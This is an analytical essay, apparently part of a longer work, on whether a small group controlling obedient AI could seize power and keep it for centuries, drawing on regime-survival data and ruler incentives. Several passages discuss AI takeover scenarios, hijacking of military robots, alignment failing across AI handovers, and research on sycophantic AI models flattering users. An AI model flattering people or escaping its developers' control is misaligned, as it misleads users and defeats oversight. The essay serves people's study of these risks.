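Fear could then cause a fight that nobody wanted. Consider two members who would both be nearly satisfied with half of everything, so that sharing is worth 95 to each of them, sole control is worth 100 and death is worth nothing. Whoever strikes first has a 90% chance of winning. If both strike at once, each has a 50% chance. If p is the chance that the other one is about to strike, then

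waiting is worth 95(1 − p) + 10p

striking is worth 90(1 − p) + 50p

Someone who was sure the other would wait would also wait, since 95 is more than 90. But if he thought the chance of an attack was more than about 11%, he would do better to attack first. Both might know this, which would give each another reason to worry.

The danger would be much smaller if neither member could gain from a surprise attack. Each could keep separate AI forces, hidden or spread out enough to survive an attack, and order them to retaliate even if he was dead. If striking first gave only a 50% chance of winning, waiting would be better unless the other member was certain to attack. But separate forces can grow at different speeds, and a member who saw that he was falling behind might decide to attack while he still had an even chance.

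## Whether anyone outside the group could remove it

A group whose members never turned on each other would still have to deal with everyone else. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, followed 280 autocratic regimes in countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as continuing for as long as the same kind of people choose the leaders and make policy. By this definition, Iran's regime survived when the last shah took over from his father in 1941 but ended when clerics took power in 1979.

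The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for regimes run by the military or by one strongman was 8. About 13% of military regimes fell in a typical year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Regimes built around a dominant party lasted about twice as long as those without one, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of a later book by the same three political scientists.

The review also reports that about a third of autocracies ended with a coup and about a quarter with an election. The other kinds of ending in the table make up about two fifths of the total. They come from QoG's *Regime Failure*, a University of Gothenburg database page that covers the same regimes. The table's last column is a judgement, since nobody has data on what loyal AI would change.

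| How the regime ended | Whose action it needed | Would loyal AI close this exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup (about a third) | Officers who join, and others who don't resist | Yes, once AI controls the weapons |
| Lost election (about a quarter) | Officials and soldiers who won't help the ruler ignore the result | Yes, if the group wants to stay |
| Popular uprising | Crowds, and soldiers who won't fire on them | Yes |
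| Civil war or insurgency | Fighters, and people who feed and hide them | Mostly |
| Foreign invasion | Another state's leaders and army | Only if no rival is strong enough |
| Insiders change the rules | The rulers themselves | No |
| The state collapses | Officials and soldiers who stop turning up | Mostly |

The table includes elections because even a dictator may need other people's help to ignore the result. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile after losing a referendum in 1988, partly because the other military commanders refused to give him emergency powers.

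The figure of 14 years depends on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, cover more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies, and split the same history into more regimes. For example, they end one Iranian regime with the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, they count nearly twice as many regimes, so regimes look shorter-lived. But they also find that coups are among the most common ways regimes end, along with changes guided by the rulers themselves.

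A small group in control of AI would most resemble a personalist autocracy. Geddes and colleagues find that more than 80% of personalist regimes ended with some use of force, and that 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in party-run regimes. These risks give a ruler a strong reason to hold on to power. Removing a ruler by force also often produces another autocracy, since fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell this way were followed by a democracy.

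### Why plotters and protesters watch each other

Muammar Gaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, as Al Majalla recounts. He could do this with so little force because coups are rarely decided by fighting. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed people involved in Ghana's many coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most officers don't want to fight their own comrades and want to end up on the winning side, so they go along with whichever side they all expect to win, and that side then wins.

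Coup plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable. The most senior officers can call a meeting and tell everyone what is going to happen. Middle-ranking officers can't do that, so they often seize a radio station and announce that they have already won.

The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because the plotters' own forces held back. The Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB secret police were among eight men who detained Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and sent tanks into the capital. On paper they commanded nearly every armed man in the country. But their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying them from the top of a tank. They planned to storm the parliament building, where Yeltsin was surrounded by tens of thousands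 of supporters. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked, partly because politicians had left the unit to take the blame for killing civilians in Vilnius that January. Other commanders also held back. The defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Uprisings are coordination games too. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will riot if one person already is, another if two are, and so on, so all 100 riot. If the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is very hard for anyone, including the ruler, to know how close a country is to revolt. Djuve and colleagues note that a sudden economic crisis can give opponents a signal to act at the same time, and *Autocratic Elections* argues that elections also make it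 easier for them to act together.

Even large uprisings bring down autocracies only when the military stops defending them, which Bou Nassif's *Endgames* comes close to calling an iron law. An essay on Saylor Academy's website surveys forty confrontations between dictators and mass protests from 1946 to 2014, and it also treats the military as deciding whether a regime survives. Uprisings have also become a more important threat. About half of all autocrats lost power through coups in the 1960s and 1970s, but by the early 2010s this had fallen below 10%, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Revolts accounted for a quarter of the autocrats ousted between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring.

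Officials can matter as much as soldiers. In March 1920 a brigade of mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. The army refused to fight the mutineers, so the elected government fled and called a general strike. Trains and power stations stopped, senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

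### When there is nobody left to refuse

Forethought argues that this dependence on other people has naturally spread power through society, and that AI could end it. If AI had done the work of Berlin's railwaymen and clerks, they could have stayed at home without stopping anything. An obedient system ordered to storm a building would do so regardless of who would be blamed or which side seemed likely to win, so a rebel broadcast would not change what it did.

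Soldiers would lose the power to bring down a ruler by refusing orders well before AI had replaced all of them. Suppose a ruler needs 60% of his forces to obey him to hold the country. If all of them are human, he falls when more than 40% refuse. If AI makes up half of his forces, more than 80% of the human soldiers have to refuse. Once AI makes up 60%, he survives even if every human soldier refuses. The real threshold could be much lower than 60%. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when they could keep other forces from stepping in.

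AI surveillance would also make organising harder. In Granovetter's crowd, a ruler could prevent the whole riot by finding and arresting the one person willing to riot alone. Secret police have always tried to do this, but they were people who could be bribed, frightened or won over. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, but in 1989 its officers mostly stood by as crowds occupied their offices.

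For a regime inside one country, loyal AI would probably prevent the kinds of events that ended most past regimes. This claim is based on how those events work, and nobody has tested it. But it doesn't depend on the exact statistics, because each kind of event required large numbers of people to do something they would no longer be able to do.

### The case for a regime that lasts almost forever

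A regime can outlast every dictatorship in history and still be far from lock-in, the state in which nobody can change its goals. A median life of 14 years corresponds to a risk of ending of about 5% a year. If AI removed 90% of that risk, the median would be about 140 years, and if it removed 99%, about 1,400 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk below one in a million. Lock-in therefore requires almost eliminating every way a regime can end, including those that rarely appear in the data because something else usually ended the regime first.

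Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if alignment works and no outsider is strong enough to interfere. AGI is AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can.

Human institutions drift from their original goals because their founders die and later members understand or value those goals differently. An institution run by AI could keep a detailed record of its goals and a copy of the system it first trusted to carry them out. It could restart that copy to ask how to handle new situations, and it could check each later system against the original and replace any that had changed. An AI enforcing a dead founder's will could not ask him what he meant. Consulting the copy would partly solve this problem, but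 the copy would still be guessing what he meant.

Error correction would keep the record intact. Suppose a description of the goals takes up a billion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a given year. With a single copy, about a thousand bits would go wrong every year. Now suppose there are five copies, and once a year the system compares them and restores each bit to whatever most of the copies have. An error survives only if at least three copies fail at the same bit in the same year. The expected number of surviving errors a year is about

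10⁹ × 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻⁸

or one every 100 million years. With seven copies, it is one every 30 trillion years or so.

This calculation is sound, but it assumes that the copies fail independently. A saboteur or a fault in the comparison software could alter all of them at once. The argument shows that ordinary decay need not change a regime's goals, but it can't rule out other causes. The result is still important because decay of one kind or another has changed the goals of every long-lived institution so far.

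The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought that totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life, had two main weaknesses. Their leaders died and were succeeded by people who believed in the system less, and both rulers and subjects could see that people lived better elsewhere. Longer lives and better surveillance would make succession less of a threat to the regime, and a world government would leave no other country to compare it with. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted that this was a guess. He also wasn't assuming that machines could replace the regime's officials.

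### What could still bring the group down

The most obvious threat to the group is AI in other people's hands. In late 2026 the United States and China both have leading AI developers and nuclear weapons, and anyone can download models that are months behind the best ones. If that continued, a group that took over one country would face others with similar systems.

But the faster AI is improving, the less protection there is in being only a few months behind. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a country six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, that country has less than 2%. A group could also be much further ahead than it appears, because companies don't release all their models. And a downloaded model is of limited use to people without data centres and factories, so the spread of models protects other governments much more than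 it protects a group's own citizens.

The group would need time to build enough robots to replace human soldiers. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and a factory that built 1,000 robot soldiers a day would take about three and a half years to replace them all. During that time, the group would still need people to mine the metal, run the factories and guard the sites. The delay would be a bigger obstacle to controlling the world than to controlling one capital, for which a few thousand machines might be enough.

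The years in which machines are replacing soldiers could be the most dangerous for the group. Soldiers who can see that they will soon be replaced have a last chance to act, and they have little reason to trust a ruler's promise to look after them later if they will have no way to enforce it. If the replacement takes five years and the group has a 10% chance of being overthrown each year, it has a 41% chance of falling before its control is complete.

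However, the soldiers would again have to coordinate, this time without a clear moment to act. Armies buy drones for ordinary military reasons, and Forethought expects competition to push them into deploying autonomous weapons too quickly. Each purchase would look much like the one before, so nobody could be sure which was the soldiers' last chance to resist. A leader who gains power relative to his allies in small steps benefits from the same uncertainty.

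Obedient AI would also create a weakness that human armies don't have. If a million machines ran the same software, someone who stole a password or found a bug might be able to stop them all at once, or take control of them. Forethought describes small groups seizing a state's military robots in this way, and a group that took power like this would have to worry about another group doing the same. For everyone else, a second takeover would mostly mean a change of rulers, since the new group would also have an army that nobody could persuade to disobey.

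Finally, alignment might be reliable enough for a group to take power but not to keep it for a million years. Each AI system would have to pass its alignment on to the system that replaces it. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of going right, the chance that a thousand in a row go right is about 37%. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a secure institution could check every new system against the original, or stop building new ones. But a group with rivals couldn't safely stop, because its rivals would overtake it. The case for very long persistence therefore depends even more on the absence of rivals than it first seems to, since rivals both threaten a regime from outside and force it to keep building new systems. If a handover did go wrong, power might pass to the AI systems themselves, which would end the group's rule without giving anyone else a say.

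### One country or the whole world

Foreign armies have ended some of the worst regimes. In 1979 Vietnam drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia, and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda after his forces had invaded Tanzania the year before. Neither ruler's own people had managed to remove him. But nobody has invaded a nuclear-armed country to depose its government, and the countries most likely to lead in AI already have nuclear weapons. Foreign rivals would probably limit a group in Washington or Beijing much more abroad than at home.

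Outside powers might also choose not to interfere. Forethought notes that they could prevent lock-in within a single state, but that states might sign treaties not to interfere with each other and use AI to make the treaties permanent. Two autocracies that each feared the other's AI might find such a treaty attractive. Each country's people would then have as little hope of outside help as the subjects of a world government, although they could still see how people in the other country lived.

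A regime in one country could become a world regime without conquering anyone at first. Forethought suggests that a country with a large lead might stop others from building powerful AI, develop weapons that shift the balance of power at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or outgrow everyone else. If one economy grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, its size relative to the rest would grow about a hundredfold within twenty years. Other governments would see this coming, and those with nuclear weapons might threaten to use them while the threat still worked. That makes a world regime harder to establish and the attempt more dangerous for everyone.

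A world regime that survived this period would have no foreign enemies, no better-run neighbour for its subjects to envy and no rival forcing it to upgrade its AI. AI alone can't prevent two of the endings in the table, foreign invasion and a change of rules by insiders, but a world regime would face only the second. A group in charge of one country seems likely to rule for many decades, but whether it would rule for many centuries is hard to predict because that would depend on what other countries did. The arguments for a reign of thousands of years or more are much stronger for a group in charge of the world. The main ways its rule could end would be a technical failure, a split in the group or a decision by the rulers to give up power.

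## Whether security and abundance would make the holders kinder

A group that nobody could remove would have nothing to fear from the people it ruled. Many people find that alarming, but some optimists think it is the best reason for hope. They argue that past rulers did terrible things because they were frightened, greedy or badly informed. A king who lost his throne might be killed, he needed other people's labor for his palaces and armies, and his officials lied to him. A ruler with aligned AI would be safe, could have almost anything without taking it from anyone, and could ask his AI for the truth.

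Optimists also think most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm. A ruler like that would make everyone prosperous once he had to give up almost nothing to do so. He would then have centuries to think about what else to do, so his values might improve. Someone persuaded by this might put the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that a truly cruel person would take over and make the world horrible at 1–10%. Optimists stress how unsure they are, and nobody has much evidence for such numbers.

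### A tiny share of a vast fortune

The best part of the argument is arithmetic. In the simple model of a ruler's generosity, suppose that before AI a ruler controlled resources R and had to hand over 30% of them, so everyone else received 0.30R. AI then removes every need to give but makes him 100 times richer. Everyone else now receives

100R × w/(1 + w)

If his weight on others (w) is 0.01, they get about 0.99R, more than three times as much as before, although nothing forces him to give. If w is 0.001, they get about 0.10R, a third of what they had. They get as much as before when w is about 0.003, meaning he cares about everyone else together roughly one three-hundredth as much as about his own ends.

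| How much richer AI makes the ruler | Weight on others (w) at which they are no worse off |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.03 |
| 100 times | 0.003 |
| 10,000 times | 0.00003 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0000003 |

If AI eventually makes the economy a million times larger, even very slight goodwill from the holders would leave everyone else richer than they are now, though far poorer than they could have been. If they had kept their 30% share while the economy grew to a hundred times its current size, R, they would have 30R instead of 0.99R.

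William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a more hopeful version in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The simple model assumes that a ruler's concern for others fades with each extra unit as quickly as his own appetites do, which is why the share he gives never changes. But a tenth palace adds little to anyone's life, while a tenth hospital may do as much good as the first. Suppose the ruler gets ln(c) from consuming c himself and values each unit that goes to others at a constant amount, a. With total resources T, he maximises

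ln(c) + a(T − c)

and the best c is 1/a. He keeps a fixed amount and gives away everything else. If a is 0.1, he keeps 10. He gives nothing while he has only 10, but he gives away 990 once he has 1,000.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this should raise the share of spending that goes to other people, but they point out that selfish wants need not fade either. Someone might want ever more shrines to himself, or want to collect galaxies. If a ruler values each unit spent on shrines even slightly more than each unit spent on other people, all the extra resources go to shrines.

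A ruler with security and wealth can still treat people badly. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until he died in 2006, had income from gas exports and faced little organised opposition. He put up a gold-plated statue of himself that turned to face the sun, renamed January after himself, and dismissed about 15,000 health workers in 2004.

### What the very rich give away

Billionaires already have more money than they could ever spend, so they are the closest thing to a test of whether abundance makes people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a real return of 5%. They also see very little correlation between how rich people are and what share they give.

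*Forbes*'s 2025 figures for the 400 richest Americans, reprinted by Graphic Online, are similar. Over their lifetimes, the 400 had given away an amount equal to 4.6% of their wealth, and 40% of them had given less than 1%. Only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest, according to Fortune (2026).

*Forbes* calculates each person's share by dividing what they have given by that amount plus what they still own. The table uses the *Forbes* figures reported in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026). The last column shows what everyone else would receive if a ruler with 100R gave the same share. For comparison, they received 0.30R before AI.

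| Person | Share given so far | Same share of 100R |
|---|---|---|
| Warren Buffett | 31.87% | 31.87R |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2.78% | 2.78R |
| Sergey Brin | 2.01% | 2.01R |
| Elon Musk | 0.06% | 0.06R |
| Larry Page | 0.03% | 0.03R |

Everyone in the table except Buffett controls, alone or with a co-founder, a company that develops leading AI. Two of the four have given enough to pass the break-even point and two haven't. This isn't a forecast of what any of them would do with absolute power. The result also depends on what counts as giving. IBTimes UK's *World's Richest Man, Least Generous?* reports that Musk has moved $8.5 billion of Tesla stock to his own foundations and that *Forbes* leaves this out. Including it would raise his share to about 1.1%, well above break-even. He also regards his companies as philanthropy.

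Some people may be waiting until they are older to give away their wealth, and a ruler who didn't age could put it off forever. The Giving Pledge is a public promise to give away most of one's wealth during life or in a will. According to Fortune (2025), nine of its 256 signers had followed through, though most of the others still had time.

A few very rich people have given away a large share of their wealth. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune. MacKenzie Scott has given away more than $26 billion and still has nearly $37 billion (Fortune, 2026), so her share is about 41% by the *Forbes* method. For a group of one or a few people, the range of giving matters more than the average, and the range is wide, since Buffett's share is about a thousand times Page's.

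These figures may make the rich look more generous than they would be with absolute power. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar the very rich donate, and argues that philanthropy also helps the rich defend their wealth and status. A ruler who paid no tax and feared no voters would have neither reason to give. On the other hand, a ruler who owned everything could not tell himself, as a billionaire can, that feeding the poor is the government's job.

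Foreign aid may be a better guide to how politicians would behave, and they are more likely than company founders to end up in control. It goes to people who can't vote in the donor country and seldom threaten it. In 2024, the rich democracies that coordinate their aid through the OECD spent about 0.33% of their national income on it. This is almost exactly the break-even share, and it includes money spent for strategic reasons or on refugees in the donor country.

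Overall, the evidence suggests that most people would give something, which may be enough if the economy grows enormously. It gives little reason to think that people give away nearly everything once their own wants are satisfied.

### What more wealth can't fix

Some rulers want to be ahead of other people, and wealth can't satisfy that want if everyone else gets richer too. Suppose the ruler in the simple model also cares about the ratio between what he has and what others have, and puts a weight v on its logarithm. The share he chooses to give is then

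(w − v)/(1 + w)

A holder's slight wish to be above others can cancel his slight wish to help them. If w, the weight he puts on helping others, is 0.01 and v, the weight he puts on being above them, is 0, others get about 0.99R out of 100R. If v rises to 0.005, they get about 0.50R. If v is 0.01 or more, he wants to give as little as possible, however rich he becomes.

The model also omits who receives the money. If the ruler gives away 0.99R, but only to the tenth of the population they care about, those people become 33 times richer than before and everyone else loses everything. The total given away is the same as if the ruler had shared it equally.

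Societies have often extended moral concern to more people because those excluded protested and went on strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this can't help beings that are unable to speak up, such as chickens, or digital minds designed never to complain. Under a group that could override everyone, people could still complain, but the group would lose nothing from a strike.

People also want more than money. A ruler could give every family a mansion and still decide what they may read and whether they may leave. The 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, written by someone who works on AI safety, objects to any benevolent dictator, human or AI. It argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances rather than because its presidents were saints or geniuses. It accepts that the risks of AI are real, but points out that governments have long used real threats to take away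 freedom, as in the McCarthy era, when Soviet spies did exist.

A ruler who believed that only one religion could save people's souls might ban the others because he cared about the people who followed them. Abundance would make it easier for him to build religious schools and pay missionaries, and it would give him no reason to doubt his belief.

A ruler who enjoys other people's suffering (w below zero) would do more harm with more resources, because he would have 100 times as much to spend on hurting them.

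### Whether safety makes rulers gentler

The Roman emperor Augustus fits the optimistic view quite well. In 43 BC, he and two other men fighting to control Rome published lists of people to kill. Ancient writers say the victims included hundreds of senators. After defeating his last rival in 30 BC, he pardoned many former enemies and governed fairly mildly for over forty years. The philosopher Seneca called this worn-out cruelty rather than mercy, but the difference mattered little to the people Augustus spared.

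Augustus still needed senators to govern his provinces and soldiers to guard them, so his mildness may have come from depending on others as much as from being secure. Mao did some of his worst harm once his colleagues could no longer restrain him, which is evidence against the idea that security makes rulers kinder.

A closer parallel to secure power may be the power that people have over animals. Many people treat their pets with great tenderness, although a dog could do nothing if they stopped. People also slaughter more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year. Abundance would probably remove one motive for keeping farmed animals in bad conditions, because farmers do it to save money and would have no need to if meat cost almost nothing to grow without animals. But lowering the price of kinder treatment helps only if someone notices the harm and wants to stop it. Many people in rich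 countries can already afford meat from animals that lived better, and most don't buy it.

A ruler whom nobody could hurt might still be anxious, since many people who are physically safe worry constantly about what others think of them. The easiest way for him to win people's affection might be to treat them well, but he could also ban mockery or surround himself with people who had learned to adore him.

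### An adviser that tells the truth

The optimistic argument relies heavily on honest advice, but today's AI models often flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who used a flattering model became surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted the flattering model more.

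Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 3,000 people and found that talking to a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. Participants considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them biased. If rulers react the same way, they may not realise they need better advice.

Developers can reduce flattery when they try. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on a test designed to provoke them. A future AI that could outwit all of a ruler's enemies would presumably also know when it was flattering him. Optimists conclude that the AI would flatter the ruler only if he ordered it to deceive him, and that few people would give such an order and then forget having done so.

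But flattery can arise without an order. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had become absurdly flattering, which nobody at the company had wanted. OpenAI traced the problem partly to training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a ruler's engineers trained each new adviser on his reactions, his irritation at bad news could make the advisers flatterers over a few years, even if he never decided to hear less bad news.

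He might also want an honest adviser that never questions his aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to politicians, who choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. Such an AI could prevent a famine caused by false reports, but not one he intended.

Even an AI adviser that never lied would have to choose which questions to raise. One adviser might keep pointing out contradictions in a ruler's beliefs, while another might ask what would make him feel most at peace. After a century of daily conversation, the first might have made him a philosopher and the second a monk. The people who trained the adviser could therefore shape the ruler's values even if neither they nor the ruler intended it.

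### Whether a ruler would ever rethink

People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong. A ruler with every comfort would have less reason to do so, and AI could entertain him whenever he felt uneasy. Optimists reply that he would have plenty of time and would only need to ask once for help in becoming wiser.

Time helps less than it seems to, because a holder could also make it impossible for himself to reconsider his values. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of seriously re-examining them and a 2% chance of doing something that rules this out, such as ordering his AI never to let him change his mind. Over a thousand years, one or the other is almost certain to happen, but the chance that the re-examination comes first is only about one in three, and living longer doesn't improve it.

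He might also reject the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. Most people would still buy it, even if they suspected that after many years of careful moral thought they could no longer justify favouring their partner and would spend the money on strangers instead.

Careful thought also may not lead different people to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people's values to walkers who leave one spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why everyone's values would converge.

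This is a good reply to the claim that reflection would make almost any ruler ideal. It is weaker against the more modest claim that he would be decent, because a ruler doesn't need a correct theory of ethics to make sure that nobody goes hungry.

### A good future and one near the best

Optimists and pessimists sometimes disagree because they use different standards. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes this century, but even then he expects the future to have less than 10% of the value it could.

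A future could fall that far short and still be wonderful. A ruler might give eight billion people long, healthy and free lives, and leave the rest of the galaxy empty forever. Most people alive today would be delighted. But on the view that it is good to create more happy lives, he would have forgone nearly all the value the future could have had. So someone could think a single ruler has a 95% chance of bringing about a good outcome and also expect him to waste most of the future.

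MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in bargains between people with different values. For example, one group might want a comfortable human civilisation in the Milky Way while another cares mainly about what happens in other galaxies. Both could get almost everything they want. This works only if people with the right values have something to bargain with. Suppose one person in a thousand would end up with those values. If power were widely shared, about eight million such people could take part. A ruling group of five people picked at random would have only a 0.5% chance of including one.

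How much this matters depends on what one values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their children could reasonably think that the first few per cent matter most.

### Compared with giving everyone powerful AI

Some optimists don't want a single ruler, but fear the alternatives more. If many people had AI that could invent new weapons, the most reckless of them might kill everyone else. Suppose 1,000 groups could each build an unstoppable weapon, and each had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one did so that year would be 63%.

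The figure would be far lower if defences worked. If other people's AI stopped 99.9% of these attacks, the chance that one would succeed in a given year would be about 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. That is about equal to the upper end of the optimists' own estimate for a horrible outcome under one ruler. Those who want to spread power argue that AI would improve vaccines and air defences along with viruses and drones. Optimists about a single ruler reply that defenders would have to succeed against every kind of weapon anyone could invent.

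History mostly favours sharing power. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and the economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that India has had no famine on that scale since it became an independent democracy. But sharing AI might let individuals build weapons that threaten the world, which sharing political power in India did not. There are also options between limiting AI to a small group and giving everyone unrestricted access. AI companies already sell access to very capable models to almost anyone while trying to block their most dangerous uses.

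### Compared with AI taking over

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers deliberately train AI to be kind and honest and can watch its behaviour far more closely than anyone can watch a child's.

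Most people and most AIs would never try to take over the world, though, so the comparison should be between the people and AIs that would. An AI that took over would have escaped its developers' control, which suggests their training had failed. Davidson thinks it might have failed only in part, leaving an AI that refused to obey but still had fairly good values. A person who took over the world would probably be more ruthless than most, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. Davidson considers those two motives less likely in an AI.

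He also gives reasons to doubt his own view. Developers may increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software. That would reward getting things done more than being kind, and an AI trained this way might fill the future with things no human would value. He accepts the optimists' point about security too, since some people behave badly only because it is useful to them, and a ruler like that might stop after gaining everything.

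Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raised a more basic objection. AI systems have often learned goals quite different from what their trainers intended, and an AI with strange goals might kill everyone while pursuing them, whereas hardly any competent human wants humanity to die out. One reply was that everyone so far has needed other people, so we don't know what someone like Hitler would have done if he could have replaced everyone he disliked with machines. Another commenter thought that even a bad ruler would want other people around, because most human wants beyond food and shelter involve other people's feelings. But a ruler might satisfy those wants by making people fear him, or might come to prefer AI companions.

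Extinction is also permanent, while a tyranny might improve. This is a strong reason to prefer a human ruler if his rule could end or he could change his mind, and a much weaker one if he had locked in his goals.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have picked up many decent values, and Davidson could well be right. If it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and a human ruler looks better. One commenter suggested that people deciding how much effort to put into alignment compare a world where alignment only just works with one where it only just fails. An AI whose alignment only just failed might keep some human values, so its rule might be less bad than that of a typical AI that had escaped control.

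## Limits set in advance, and whether they would hold

If a small group with aligned AI might rule for centuries, the best time to limit it is before it takes power. Today's leaders might agree to such limits. Forethought points out that nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even very powerful people have a reason to want protection from one another. But the limits would have to keep working after the people they bind become able to break any promise.

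### Why some autocrats tie their own hands

Most dictatorships have institutions that appear to limit the ruler. According to Meng, between 1946 and 2008 autocrats had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, and 93% of autocracies had a constitution. Many of these institutions did not restrain the ruler. Guinea's National Assembly, for example, met twice a year to endorse what Ahmed Sékou Touré had already decided.

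Meng therefore looked for limits that gave power to someone who could replace the ruler. She studied 46 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa up to 2010. She recorded for each whether the constitution had term limits and rules of succession, and whether the ruler appointed people to posts such as vice-president and defence minister and kept them in place. Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average.

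Rulers who began weak, such as the successors of famous founding presidents, accepted such limits more often than rulers who began strong, such as independence leaders and officers who had staged coups. Weak rulers who accepted limits faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in power longer than weak rulers who didn't. Meng judges strength by how each ruler came to power. This measure is crude, but the limits can't have caused the weakness, because it was judged from events before the ruler accepted them.

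Meng, in *Accessing the State*, explains the pattern with a model in which a ruler and a rival elite divide an income of 1 in each of two periods. The elite's chance of winning a rebellion, p, varies at random between 0 and a maximum, m. The winner takes everything from then on, but fighting leaves only a fraction σ of the income. Before making an offer, the ruler can hand over powerful posts, which raises the elite's lowest possible chance of winning next period from 0 to g. The elite accepts an offer x today if

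x + σ(g + m)/2 ≥ 2σp

The left side is what the elite gets by staying loyal, now and on average next period. The right side is what it can expect from rebelling now.

Suppose σ and m are both 0.9. If p is 0.5, the ruler can keep the elite loyal by paying it about half of today's income, and doesn't need to hand over any posts. If p is 0.9, even all of today's income isn't enough, because the elite expects to be weaker next period and to get less. The ruler has to raise g to about 0.48, so that a rebellion next period would have at least a 48% chance of success. With these numbers, rulers limit themselves only when p is above about 0.78, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would never do so.

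The model doesn't allow the ruler to take the posts back, but real rulers often try to. Suharto gradually turned Indonesia's army from a partner into a tool of his own rule. *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation* (Cheung, 2024) studies how rulers who look weak manage to dismantle the structures around them.

### Why the English limits lasted

In 1628 Charles I of England agreed not to tax his subjects without Parliament's consent. The next year he dissolved Parliament, and he ruled without it for eleven years, raising money by stretching old royal rights. He called it back only when he needed to pay for a war against the Scots.

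The limits that Parliament imposed after the revolution of 1688 lasted much better. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that these limits made the Crown's promises believable, because the king could no longer change the terms of a loan alone. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later, which suggests that lenders trusted the new arrangement.

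Critics doubt that 1688 changed the economy so much. Gregory Clark found that returns on land and other private capital hardly responded to it, so property was probably fairly safe already. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government kept paying high interest rates for decades. More relevant here, Gary Cox asked why the Crown couldn't take back the veto it had given Parliament. Part of his answer, as Meng describes it, is that Parliament also gained control over how the government spent its tax revenue. A king who dismissed Parliament would soon have been unable to pay his soldiers.

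A limit lasts when someone can enforce it and gains from doing so. Parliament wanted to restrain Charles I in 1629 but couldn't. After 1688 it could, and its members had their own money and lives to protect. A small group whose machines did the work and the fighting would not need anyone to vote it money, so Parliament's method of withholding money would fail against it.

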